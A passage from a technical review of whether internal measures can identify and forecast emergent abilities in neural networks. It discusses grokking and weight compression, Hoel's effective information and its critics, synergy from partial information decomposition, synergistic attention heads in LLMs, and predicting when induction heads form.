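In grokking, the compressed size of the weights falls as accuracy on new pairs rises. The modular-addition circuit has largely formed by then, so the drop in the whole network's complexity probably reflects the removal of memorised answers more than the formation of the circuit. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that several measures of complexity fall together when a network groks, but it presents simplification as a hypothesis about transformers, not a proof of how training works.

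DeMoss and colleagues go further and suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism that drives grokking. To encourage it, they penalised the *spectral entropy* of each weight matrix,

H = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ,

where sᵢ is each singular value's share of the total. The exponential of H gives an effective number of patterns. If four patterns are equally strong, the effective number is 4. If one has 97% of the strength and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2. Networks trained with this penalty grokked and were the most compressible in the study. However, the training method also added noise to the weights and used weight decay, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer patterns would have been enough to cause grokking.

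The causal evidence is more direct for the overall size of the weights. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* identifies this size as a control on how long grokking takes and measures its effect. But smaller weights don't necessarily contain less information. A weight that can range up to a maximum r, in steps of size s, holds about log₂(r/s) bits. Halving r removes one bit if s stays the same, and none if s also halves. DeMoss and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay can keep storing information in fine detail.

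A network can improve while its weights become less compressible, as happened with the Pythia models. Compression of the whole network therefore can't be a general requirement for new abilities, though a single ability might still depend on a compact mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues mention work that estimates the coefficient for individual parts of a network and particular kinds of data. For an internal criterion, these estimates would be more useful than one number for the whole model, provided that researchers also showed by ablation or patching that the part produces the ability.

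## Does a network gain causal power at a coarser scale?

Some researchers think a coarse description of a system, besides being shorter than a detailed one, can be a better account of what causes what. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi argue in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013) that in some systems the large-scale states have stronger causal relationships than the detailed states that make them up. They call this *causal emergence*, a term another research school uses for a measure of synergy. Hoel accepts that fixing all the details also fixes the large-scale state, and he doesn't claim that large-scale states act independently of the details.

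If the theory applied to neural networks, it would make the internal criterion quantitative. An ability might count as emergent if the mechanism behind it had stronger causal relationships at a coarser scale than at a finer one.

### Effective information

To measure causal strength, Hoel and his colleagues imagine setting a system to each of its possible states equally often and recording the next state. The mutual information between the two is the *effective information*, or EI. The equal frequencies imitate a randomised trial, in which the experimenter assigns treatments by chance. If a system has N states and T(i,j) is the chance of moving from state i to state j, then

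EI = (1/N) Σ T(i,j) log₂ [ N T(i,j) / Σₖ T(k,j) ],

where the first sum runs over all pairs of states.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the theory with the four-state system described earlier, in which states 1, 2 and 3 lead to one another at random and state 4 never changes. Setting the system to state 4 narrows the next state from four possibilities to one, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Setting it to any other state narrows the four possibilities to three, which gives log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits. The EI of the individual states is the average, 3/4 × 0.415 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.81 bits. If states 1, 2 and 3 form group A and state 4 forms group B, each group always leads to itself, so the EI of the groups is 1 bit, a gain of about 0.19 bits.

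Two things can lower EI. One is noise, when a state can lead to several others. The other is overlap, when several states lead to the same one. Hoel measures them with

determinism = 1 − (average uncertainty about the next state, given the current one) / log₂ N,

degeneracy = 1 − (uncertainty about the next state overall) / log₂ N,

which give EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ N. The four-state system has noise but no overlap. The last two rows below show a system with overlap but no noise. It has eight states, of which the first seven all lead to state 1 and the eighth never changes.

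| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | log₂ N | EI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four detailed states | 0.406 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Groups A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight detailed states | 1 | 0.819 | 3 | 0.54 |
| First seven states as one group, eighth as another | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The factor log₂ N increases with the number of states, so merging states raises EI only if it removes enough noise or overlap to make up for the smaller N.

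### Where the extra information comes from

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the eight-state example in a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, to argue that the gain is only a "normalization issue". The same problem is easy to see with four states. An experimenter who sets each of the four equally often puts the system in group A three quarters of the time. One who sets the two groups equally often puts it in A only half the time. The two EI values therefore come from different experiments. This is the mutual information when both descriptions use the same frequencies:

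| How often the experimenter sets A and B | Detailed states | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| A 3/4, B 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A 1/2, B 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's theory compares the top left figure with the bottom right one, but there is no gain within any row. In a fair comparison of this kind, the groups can never score higher than the detailed states, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the group.

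The ties in the table still show that the groups lose no information, as screening off requires. Maximising EI, by contrast, can favour groups that lose some. Suppose that state 1 now leads to state 4 one time in ten, while states 2 and 3 still never do. Grouping the states into A and B still gives the highest EI of the 15 possible groupings, raising it from 0.73 to 0.89 bits. But when both descriptions use the frequencies 3/4 and 1/4, grouping reduces the information from 0.73 to 0.69 bits. A no longer screens off the detail, because the chance of moving to state 4 depends on whether the system is in state 1.

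Eberhardt and Lee (2022), whom Hoel also lists among the critics of equal frequencies, argue in *Causal Emergence* that the theory's macro variables can make interventions ambiguous. The modified system is an example. Setting it to A has no single effect, because the chance of reaching B is 10% from state 1 and zero from states 2 and 3. Hoel's method averages these to about 3%. Eberhardt and Lee also show that grouping states and then looking further ahead in time can give a different result from looking ahead first and then grouping.

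### Hoel's reply

In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel replies that matching the frequencies makes no sense for large-scale causes. To find out whether a switch controls a light, people compare "up" with "down". They don't test one position more often because more arrangements of atoms correspond to it. If they did, the measured influence of the switch would depend on facts about its atoms that have nothing to do with the light.

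This is a good reason to use equal frequencies when studying a switch, but it doesn't show that the switch has more causal power than its atoms. In the same experiment, knowing the exact arrangement of atoms would give at least as much information about the light. Hoel does accept a related criticism, that nobody has proved that EI is the best or only measure of causal strength.

*When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2016) also compares EI with Shannon's theory of communication. The information that passes through a noisy channel depends on how often the sender uses each symbol, and the maximum is the channel's capacity. The original four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, and setting A and B equally often reaches it. On this reading, grouping the states reveals an efficient way to control the system. This could help someone steer a network, but it doesn't mean that the network's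 internal states occur with those frequencies when it runs on its own.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel agrees that a theory of causal emergence shouldn't depend on the assumptions behind EI. The new version starts from two more basic ideas. A cause is *sufficient* to the extent that it makes the effect likely, and *necessary* to the extent that the effect would be unlikely without it. Determinism and degeneracy are the corresponding measures for a whole system, and the new score is simply

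determinism − degeneracy,

without the factor log₂ N. Hoel still recommends equal frequencies but says that gains can appear without them.

They do appear in the four-state system. The score rises from 0.41 for the detailed states to 1 for the groups with equal frequencies, and to 0.81 when the groups have frequencies of 3/4 and 1/4. But in the second case both descriptions carry the same 0.81 bits. The scores differ because this amount is divided by 2 for the four states and by 1 for the two groups. The score measures how much of its maximum a description achieves, and a high score is easier to reach with fewer states.

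Another of Hoel's examples has eight states in two groups of four, where each state leads at random to a member of its own group. The EI is 1 bit at both scales, so there is no causal emergence under the old theory. The new score rises from 1/3 to 1, and Hoel presents this as a case of emergence that the old theory could not detect. However, the old result also follows from Aaronson's objection. When the groups are the same size, setting the states equally often also sets the groups equally often, and the gain disappears.

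Hoel has a better argument, which is based on necessity. For a thermostat to read 20 °C, the room has to be at that temperature, but its particles don't have to be in one exact arrangement, because many others would produce the same reading. Similarly, the four-state system doesn't have to start in state 1 to end up in A, since states 2 and 3 would also lead there. This is a good reason to prefer the coarse explanation, even if the coarse state carries no extra information.

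The new theory also gives credit to more than one scale. It follows a path from fine to coarse descriptions and records how much each step adds to the score. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to every possible path, giving a grouping credit only for improving on the best of the finer groupings beneath it. In one five-state system, only 5 of the 52 possible groupings received any credit. The largest share went to the most intuitive grouping, which separated a starting state, two states that form a cycle, and two end states.

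The 2025 theory originally discarded any grouping that misdescribed the detailed system's behavior over the next five steps. This requirement would rule out groups A and B in the modified four-state system. Jansma and Hoel drop it because, they report, it made no significant difference to their results. Keeping it would be safer for an internal criterion, because without it a high score doesn't guarantee that the groups screen off the detail.

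### Effective information in small networks

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, measured EI between neighbouring layers of neural networks. They set the neurons in one layer to independent random values and recorded the next layer's activations. They then binned the activations and calculated the mutual information between the two layers. EI measured this way depends on the network's connections and not on a particular dataset, unlike the measures used in information bottleneck research.

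The team trained two types of tiny network, three of each. One type sorted iris flowers into three species and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. To make the calculation feasible, the team shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and kept only the digits 0 to 4.

Judging by eye, the team found that EI changed most when the loss was falling fastest and stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit, improving on the training data but not on new data. In many layers, individual connections first became better at passing on changes, which raised EI, and later their effects overlapped more, which lowered it. When the team added redundant layers to the digit network, EI in those layers hardly changed.

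Growing weights alone may cause some of these changes. For a single connection to a neuron with an S-shaped activation function, the team found that EI peaks at a weight of about 2.7 and then declines, for the same reason that growing weights can look like compression in information bottleneck research.

The study shows that EI responds to learning, but it doesn't test causal emergence. The team measured EI only between individual neurons and layers of neurons, and didn't group the neurons' states into coarser ones to check whether EI rose.

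Nobody appears to have applied the theory to a large transformer since then. In 2025, Hoel still described the analysis of deep networks as a possible future use. Some later work on causal emergence uses neural networks as tools to analyze other data. Yuan and colleagues describe one, the Neural Information Squeezer, that learns to find useful coarse-grainings in data including brain recordings.

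### Obstacles in large networks

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the width of a layer. Six neurons with eight bins each have 262,144 joint states, and Marrow and colleagues used 10 million random samples to get stable estimates for layers of this size. A layer with 64 activations would have about 18 billion billion joint states even with two bins each. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) works with continuous values, but only for linear systems, and transformers aren't linear.

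Researchers also have to choose the range of values to set. Suppose a neuron passes on any input between 0 and 1 unchanged and outputs 1 for anything larger. With bins 0.1 wide, random inputs between 0 and 1 give an EI of 3.3 bits. Random inputs between 0 and 10 give only 0.7 bits for the same neuron, because nine out of ten produce the same output. Many activations in a transformer have no fixed upper limit, so there is no obvious range to use. Setting activations independently also produces combinations that may never occur when the model processes real text.

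The search for the best coarse-graining is another obstacle. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, eight in 4,140, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Jansma and Hoel sampled from the possible groupings, but their largest systems still had only 40 states. Hoel has also adapted a shortcut that avoids the search by estimating the gain from the singular values of the table of transition probabilities, but the table for a large network would be too big to write down. The layers on either side of a connection also have different neurons, so researchers would have to choose a grouping for each layer.

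A more practical approach would be to start with a variable researchers have already found, such as the carry in a network that adds. They could use activation patching to set the carry to 0 and 1 equally often and measure how much information it gives about the answer's next digit. They could then hold the carry and the digits being added fixed, vary the rest of the network's activations within their normal range, and check whether the answer's next digit changes. This would test screening off without searching through trillions of groupings or relying on a comparison of EI at different scales.

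## Can synergy between parts serve as the test of emergence?

Hoel's theory compares descriptions of a system at different scales, while the other school of causal emergence compares a whole with its parts. This second school looks for *synergy*, information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy as a common standard for attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people who work with AI. Researchers can calculate synergy exactly in small examples, but they have to estimate it in real networks, and the estimates depend heavily on the method.

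### Information that only a combination carries

*Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two sources give about a target into four amounts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

Redundancy is the information about Y that either source provides by itself. Unique information comes from only one of them. X₁ alone therefore provides redundancy + unique₁, and X₂ alone provides redundancy + unique₂.

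Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and Y is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only one of the coins has an even chance of guessing Y, but someone who sees both knows Y for certain, so the whole bit is synergy. If X₁, X₂ and Y are instead three copies of the same coin flip, either source alone determines Y and the other adds nothing, so the whole bit is redundancy.

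Most cases are less clear, because mutual information supplies only three equations for the four unknowns. Researchers have to add a rule for one of the amounts, and no rule has all the properties they would like. A common choice, *minimum mutual information*, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts that the two sources give alone. These are the results in bits:

| Target | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundancy | Synergy |
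|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two random bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A bit that both sources copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if two random bits are both 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| A list of two unrelated bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When the target is 1 only if both bits are 1, Riedl and Rosas's different measure gives a synergy of 0.31 bits instead of 0.50. It measures the most information one could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either bit separately. The minimum rule's result is more worrying when the target is a list of the two unrelated bits. It reports one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, although nothing needs combining and most people would say that each source supplies one bit of unique information. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can report redundancy between uncorrelated sources, and they recommend checking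 any software on simple cases like these.

### Comparing a macro variable with its parts

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to systems that change over time. They call a macro variable V causally emergent if it gives information about the system's future that no single part gives. They proved that a system has such a variable exactly when its parts carry synergy about their joint future, so in principle nobody has to guess V in advance.

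In practice, the number of terms in the decomposition grows so fast that a full calculation becomes intractable with six or more sources. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a shortcut, which takes the information V gives about its own future and subtracts what each part gives about it:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

In a simple example, ten units hold random bits, and V is their *parity*, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. At each step, the units take new random values with the same parity. The current parity therefore predicts the next one perfectly, giving 1 bit of information. A single unit gives no information about the next parity, because the other nine are equally likely to make the total odd or even. So Ψ = 1 − 10 × 0 = 1. If the parity stayed the same in only nine steps out of ten, Ψ would be 0.53.

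Now suppose that all ten units hold the same bit and keep it forever, and V is that bit. V still predicts itself perfectly, but each unit also predicts V perfectly, so Ψ = 1 − 10 × 1 = −9.

The second system has no synergy, so a positive Ψ would have been wrong. But the −9 comes from subtracting the same bit ten times, which can also make Ψ negative when there is synergy. Suppose each unit holds a private bit and a copy of one shared bit, and both the shared bit and the parity of the private bits persist. If V contains the shared bit and the parity, Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8, even though the emergent parity from the first example is still there. A positive Ψ is therefore sufficient to establish emergence, but not necessary.

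In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this by adding back n − 1 times the information that all n parts share. The copied bit then correctly scores 0 and the mixed system scores 1. Unlike Ψ, the corrected measure requires researchers to choose a rule for redundancy.

The correction can also change which of two systems seems more emergent. Sas and colleagues simulated flocks of ten birds and used the centre of the flock as V. A loose flock, whose birds keep some distance apart, had a Ψ of 0.63, compared with −1.39 for a rigid flock, whose birds don't avoid each other at all. Adding back the information that all ten birds share changed these values to 0.78 and 0.66. When the team also corrected for information shared by smaller groups, the rigid flock had the higher value. They caution that they would need to explore more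 settings to draw a firm conclusion.

### Synergy as a criterion for AI

Riedl and Rosas treat synergy as necessary for emergence: an AI system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. But when they analyse people working with AI, they treat any synergy above zero as sufficient, a much weaker standard that a single exclusive-or gate would meet.

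If the test were synergy between inputs, every network that can do modular addition would pass, including one that has memorised all the answers. When two numbers are random, either one alone gives no information about their sum modulo 113, but the two together determine it, which is log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, of synergy. This synergy is a property of the task, so a useful criterion has to measure synergy between the network's internal parts.

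Riedl and Rosas count it as an advantage that their criterion doesn't depend on how a test scores performance, but this is only partly right, because somebody still has to choose the outcome. Suppose a model gives two-digit answers and gets each digit right half the time, independently of the other. Under the minimum rule, the two digits have 0.5 bits of synergy about whether the whole answer is right, but 1 bit about how many digits are right. The criterion is met either way because both figures are above zero, but partial credit doubles the synergy.

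They recommend three tests, taken from *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of this approach:

| Test | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence capacity | Synergy of each pair of parts about the pair's joint next state, often summarised by the median | Finds only synergy between two parts |
| Unique information | What a chosen V reveals about the system's future and the parts don't | Needs the full statistics of the system |
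| Ψ | What V reveals about its own future, minus what each part reveals | Redundancy can hide synergy |

The pairwise test misses emergence in the theory's own standard example, the ten units with a conserved parity. The current state of any two units gives no information about their next state because the other eight are unknown, so every pair scores zero. The test can also find synergy where there is no interaction. Two unconnected units that each keep their own random bit are a case of the list of unrelated bits, so they score 1 bit of synergy under the minimum rule.

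Riedl and Rosas answer the objection that ordinary mutual information would suffice by arguing that it mixes synergy with redundancy, but they don't want to replace established measures. They also accept the *O-information*, which measures the balance between synergy and redundancy and requires less computation, as long as researchers keep the two concepts apart. They see their framework as compatible with theories that compare scales, including Hoel's effective information, because those theories don't identify the type of information an interaction carries about a target. They consider it an empirical question whether attention heads, groups of agents and human–AI teams have anything in common.

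These replies are reasonable, but they make the decomposition more a way of describing emergence than a test for it. A claim made in its terms is only as falsifiable as the estimator used to support it. The theory also doesn't settle how to set up the estimate. Riedl and Rosas say that researchers have to choose the parts, the target, the timescale and the redundancy measure, and should check whether other choices give the same result.

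The choice of parts alone can create or remove synergy. Suppose two units hold bits that are random except that their parity is conserved. Neither unit alone predicts the next parity, but together they do, so there is 1 bit of synergy. The same system can be described by the first unit and the parity. This description contains the same information, but the parity is now one of the parts and its current value predicts its next one, so the synergy is gone. The same choice arises in transformers, where a meaningful variable, such as the state of a board square in OthelloGPT, is often a direction across many activations, so a network could have synergy between its neurons but none between its features.

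More synergy doesn't necessarily mean better performance. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. Both Ψ and pairwise synergy were significantly above zero, but neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, with agents that took different roles but pursued the same goal.

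### Synergy during grokking

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured synergy between neurons while small networks learned addition modulo 97. They used the O-information,

Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z₋ⱼ)],

where Z is a set of n variables, Z₋ⱼ is the set without variable j, and H is uncertainty in bits. For two random bits and their exclusive-or, Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. For three copies of one bit, Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. A negative value means that synergy outweighs redundancy.

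The networks had 250 hidden neurons, far too many to test in every combination, so the team sorted them into ten clusters of similar neurons. They then calculated Ω for every combination of clusters and recorded the most synergistic and most redundant results. With light weight decay, they describe five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls |
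| Divergence | Falls | Falls |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises |

Accuracy on new pairs rose during decoupling, while synergy was falling. Clauw and colleagues suggest that the network had already found a general solution by then and was removing interactions it didn't need. Riedl and Rosas cite this study as partial support for their prediction that networks shift abruptly from redundancy to synergy at the moment they generalise. The study does show a rise in synergy, but it came earlier than they predict.

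Their explanation of the delay is also doubtful. They argue that a synergistic target provides almost no gradient to follow until the optimiser reaches a coordinated set of weights. But Barak and colleagues, whose work on sparse parity they cite, found a small useful gradient from the first step and steady progress throughout the plateau.

To test whether synergy matters for generalisation, Clauw and colleagues trained only the neurons in the most synergistic combination, with the others set to zero. With light weight decay, this smaller network did about as well as the full one. With heavier weight decay it grokked sooner, but the remaining neurons did not do much worse. An early peak in synergy also seemed to separate the settings that grokked from those that never did, although the team tried only a few. They describe these findings as preliminary.

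The measurements have two further problems. First, the team estimated uncertainty with a Gaussian method, which accounts only for correlations between pairs of rescaled variables. Exclusive-or is the standard example of synergy, but no two of its three variables are correlated, so such a method would find no synergy in it. Second, Ω has no target. It describes how the neurons' activity is related rather than what it reveals about the answer, so it doesn't directly test the criterion of Riedl and Rosas.

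### A measure that falls and then rises

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tracked Ψ in a network that predicts chaotic systems. The network had 500 neurons with fixed random connections, followed by a small trainable layer, the *bottleneck*. Its input was a series of ten noisy measurements generated from three hidden variables. After training on three systems, the network could also predict three others, but a version without the bottleneck could not. Rajpal and Goodman used three numbers summarising the bottleneck's activity as V, and the 500 neurons as the parts.

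The prediction error fell steadily during training, but Ψ first fell and then rose to its highest value. Harder tasks ended with a higher Ψ. Rajpal and Goodman interpret the turning point as a switch from memorisation to generalisation, as in grokking. The comparison with grokking is weak. Training used fresh rotations of the systems and new starting points for each batch, so there was no fixed set of examples to memorise, and the error didn't change suddenly late in training.

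It is also unclear how far the rise in Ψ reflects synergy. With 500 neurons, even 0.01 bits from each would subtract 5 bits from Ψ. Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge that Ψ can be negative in large systems, and they treat any increase as a gain in emergence. However, Rosas and colleagues proved only that a positive value is enough for emergence, not that a less negative value means more of it. If nine of the ten units with the copied bit stop carrying it and turn random, Ψ rises from −9 to 0 even though the system has no synergy at any point.

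The two terms of Ψ are more informative when examined separately. Errors were lower when V predicted its own future well. Among networks where V did this equally well, errors were lower when individual neurons carried less information about V. This suggests that networks generalise better when they spread a predictable variable over many neurons. But this is a correlation, and Rajpal and Goodman say they don't know whether an emergent representation is necessary for generalisation. Their estimates also capture only linear relationships.

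### Synergistic heads in language models

The evidence from large language models comes from Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They had models write 100-token answers to a range of prompts. At each token, they recorded the length of every attention head's output vector as a measure of how active the head was. For each pair of heads, they then estimated how much synergy and redundancy persisted from one token to the next. They averaged each figure over all pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads on both averages, and subtracted one rank from the other.

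In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The *experts* in DeepSeek V2 Lite, sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens, showed the same pattern. Pythia-1B lacked the pattern at its earliest checkpoints and developed it gradually during training, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it. The study doesn't link the pattern's appearance to any particular ability.

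It is less certain what these ranks measure. Each head's activity is recorded as the length of a vector, which leaves out the vector's direction, and the direction may contain the relevant information. If a head represented "singular" and "plural" by vectors of equal length that pointed in opposite directions, its recorded activity would be the same for both. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and that they left out the MLP layers. The target is also the heads' own next activity, not the answer to the prompt.

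The team calculated redundancy with a measure closely related to the minimum rule. Like that rule, it finds one bit of synergy in the list of unrelated bits. Heads that each follow their own steady pattern without interacting could therefore look synergistic. Because the analysis covers only pairs, it could also miss synergy among three or more heads. Ranks are relative, so every model has a most synergistic quarter, however little synergy it contains.

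The experiments that interfere with the heads are more persuasive. Removing heads from most to least synergistic changed the models' output probabilities more than removing them in random order. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads lowered accuracy much more than adding it to random heads. Adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered accuracy the least.

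This is good evidence that the ranking identifies important components, but not that synergy makes them important. The highly ranked heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while random heads are spread throughout the model, so the difference may come from the layers. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layers would help show whether synergy or layer position explains the difference.

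The team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only the most synergistic half of its attention heads, the most redundant half or a random half. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, training the synergistic half gave significantly better results on MATH. Under supervised training on example solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training encourages memorisation, which can use any part of the network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation.

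The gains from reinforcement learning are measured against the typical variation between runs, so they show how consistent the differences were rather than how big. The gap between the synergistic and redundant halves was about five times that variation, and the gap between the synergistic and random halves was about 1.4 times. If runs typically varied by 0.3 percentage points, the larger gap would be only 1.5 points. Each condition had five runs, which may be too few to detect a small benefit under supervised training, and all the runs used one model. The two kinds of training also used different datasets, so the contrast between them may not come from the training method.

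Several studies have removed or skipped middle layers of language models with little loss, and *ShortGPT*, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues discuss, reports more redundancy among layers than expected. These findings don't strictly contradict the synergy results, because the two lines of work define redundancy differently. The pruning studies call a layer redundant if the model works nearly as well without it, whereas in information theory, parts are redundant if they carry the same information. A layer that contributes almost nothing would be redundant only in the first sense.

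Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies used tasks that don't require the model to combine much information. Their own results on MATH fit this explanation, but they didn't test it against easier tasks. A direct test would be to remove the same middle-layer heads and compare the damage on two sets of similarly difficult questions, one where a single clue gives the answer and one where the model has to combine several.

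## Can internal signs forecast an ability before it appears?

An internal criterion is easiest to apply after an ability has appeared, when researchers know what to look for. It would be more useful if researchers could also use signs inside a network to predict what that network will learn later in its training run, what another network of the same size will learn, or what a larger model will be able to do. In each case, these predictions would need to improve on forecasts made without looking inside the network.

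| Forecast | What the forecaster can examine | Rival that needs no view of the internals |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the same run | The checkpoints saved so far | The network's loss and scores so far |
| Another run of the same size | Finished runs with other seeds, data or settings | How often, and when, those runs gained the ability |
| A larger model | Smaller models | Pretraining loss, or scores after further training on the task |

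### When induction heads will form

Researchers have seen induction heads form after as few as 64 million tokens of training and after as many as 3 billion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predict the timing from two training settings. The batch size B is the number of text passages a model processes before each update of its weights, and the context length C is the number of tokens in each passage. Their formula is

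number of updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

It comes from 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters, 29 of which they trained themselves on English web text. To date the change in each model, they fitted three straight lines to the curve of the best head's prefix-matching score and took the first bend. For a few settings, the formula works out like this:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates until the heads form | Tokens until the heads form |
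|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2,200 | 71 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

Larger batches and longer contexts reduce the number of updates but increase the number of tokens. The number of parameters made no measurable difference.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates how well the formula predicts, because the token count is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, and the forecaster already knows B and C. In stricter tests, which fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, R² was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. Timing also varied little when the team repeated six of the settings with three random seeds.

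The team then trained 60 models on artificial text to find out when induction heads fail to form. They controlled how often a token reappeared and how often it was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of positions contained a reappearing token, heads formed if the following token matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 20% of the time or less. When the following token matched only 10% of the time, heads never formed, however often tokens reappeared.

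These forecasts apply to new runs and larger models, but they use only training settings and statistics of the text, much as the percolation model uses the number of objects and properties. Researchers need to look inside the network only to check the forecasts.

Context length is another case where a forecast from a simplified network can transfer poorly. Doubling the context roughly quadruples the training time in Muşat and colleagues' minimal task, but in ordinary text it reduces the number of updates needed by about a third. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another artificial task. They suggest that a longer context makes the right token harder to find but also provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, and that these benefits outweigh the added difficulty in ordinary text.

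### Warnings within a run

An internal sign can give a warning during a training run only if it changes before the network's outputs do. In BERT, syntactic attention changed before grammatical performance did. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result for factual knowledge: circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, and performance improved rapidly afterwards.

How much warning an internal sign gives depends on how finely researchers measure the model's outputs. In a 125-million-parameter model, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads began to form slightly before the model became more accurate at completing repeated sequences. But the average rank of the right token among the model's 50,257 options began to improve at about the same time as the heads began to form, so tracking the rank would have given about as much warning as tracking the heads.

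In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) tested whether an internal measure taken early in training predicts a network's final performance. They used reinforcement learning to train networks in six simulated environments, with tasks ranging from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In each environment, they ran every combination of two training algorithms and two network designs with ten seeds, for 240 runs in total.

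Like the Ψ that Rajpal and Goodman tracked, Pigozzi and Levin's measure of causal emergence is based on synergy. They applied it to the activity of 64 neurons. To make the calculation manageable, they divided the neurons into two groups and averaged the activity in each, which discards most of the detail.

They then trained a random forest, a standard prediction program, to predict each run's final reward from measurements taken in the first 20% of training. They judged it by the rank correlation between predicted and actual rewards in runs left out of the forest's training data. For comparison, they tested five other measures of the same activations: entropy, mutual information, autocorrelation, effective dimension and magnitude.

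| Comparison | Result in the six environments |
|---|---|
| Causal emergence or the best single rival | Causal emergence better in all 6 |
| Causal emergence or all five rivals together | Causal emergence better in 1, equal in 1, worse in 4 |
| All five rivals, with or without causal emergence | Better with it in 3, no worse in 3 |

Pigozzi and Levin show the correlations in plots and report which differences were significant, but they don't state the values.

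Causal emergence seems to add some information to the other measures. But those measures don't include the most obvious one, the reward the agent is earning after 20% of training. An agent that walks well by then will probably walk well at the end. The analysis also appears to pool the different algorithms and designs in each environment. If one algorithm usually earns higher rewards and also produces a distinctive pattern of causal emergence, the measure could predict reward just because it differs between algorithms.

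The sign of the relationship also varied. Over a whole run, increases in causal emergence went with higher reward in five environments and with lower reward in the Minecraft-like one. The study also predicts how well an agent will eventually do, not when it will gain a new ability.

### Predicting results on an untested task

Internal representations may also help predict how a model learns a task it hasn't been tested on. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed 53 simple tasks, such as making a noun plural, and 38 composite tasks, such as making a noun plural and then writing it in capitals. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each of several public models, which had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters.

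Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 80%, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.81. Composite tasks were usually learned no earlier than their components, although 22 of 76 broke this pattern. The shared order could help forecast another run, but it is based entirely on task scores. The correlation also fell to about 0.5 when "learned" meant reaching a set fraction of each model's own best score.

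For the internal part of the study, the team represented each task by a vector, usually the average of a model's activations at one layer just before it answers. They then hid the results for one composite task and predicted them with

predicted accuracy at time t = Σ wⱼ × (accuracy on task j at time t),

where the weights wⱼ depend on how similar the tasks' vectors are.

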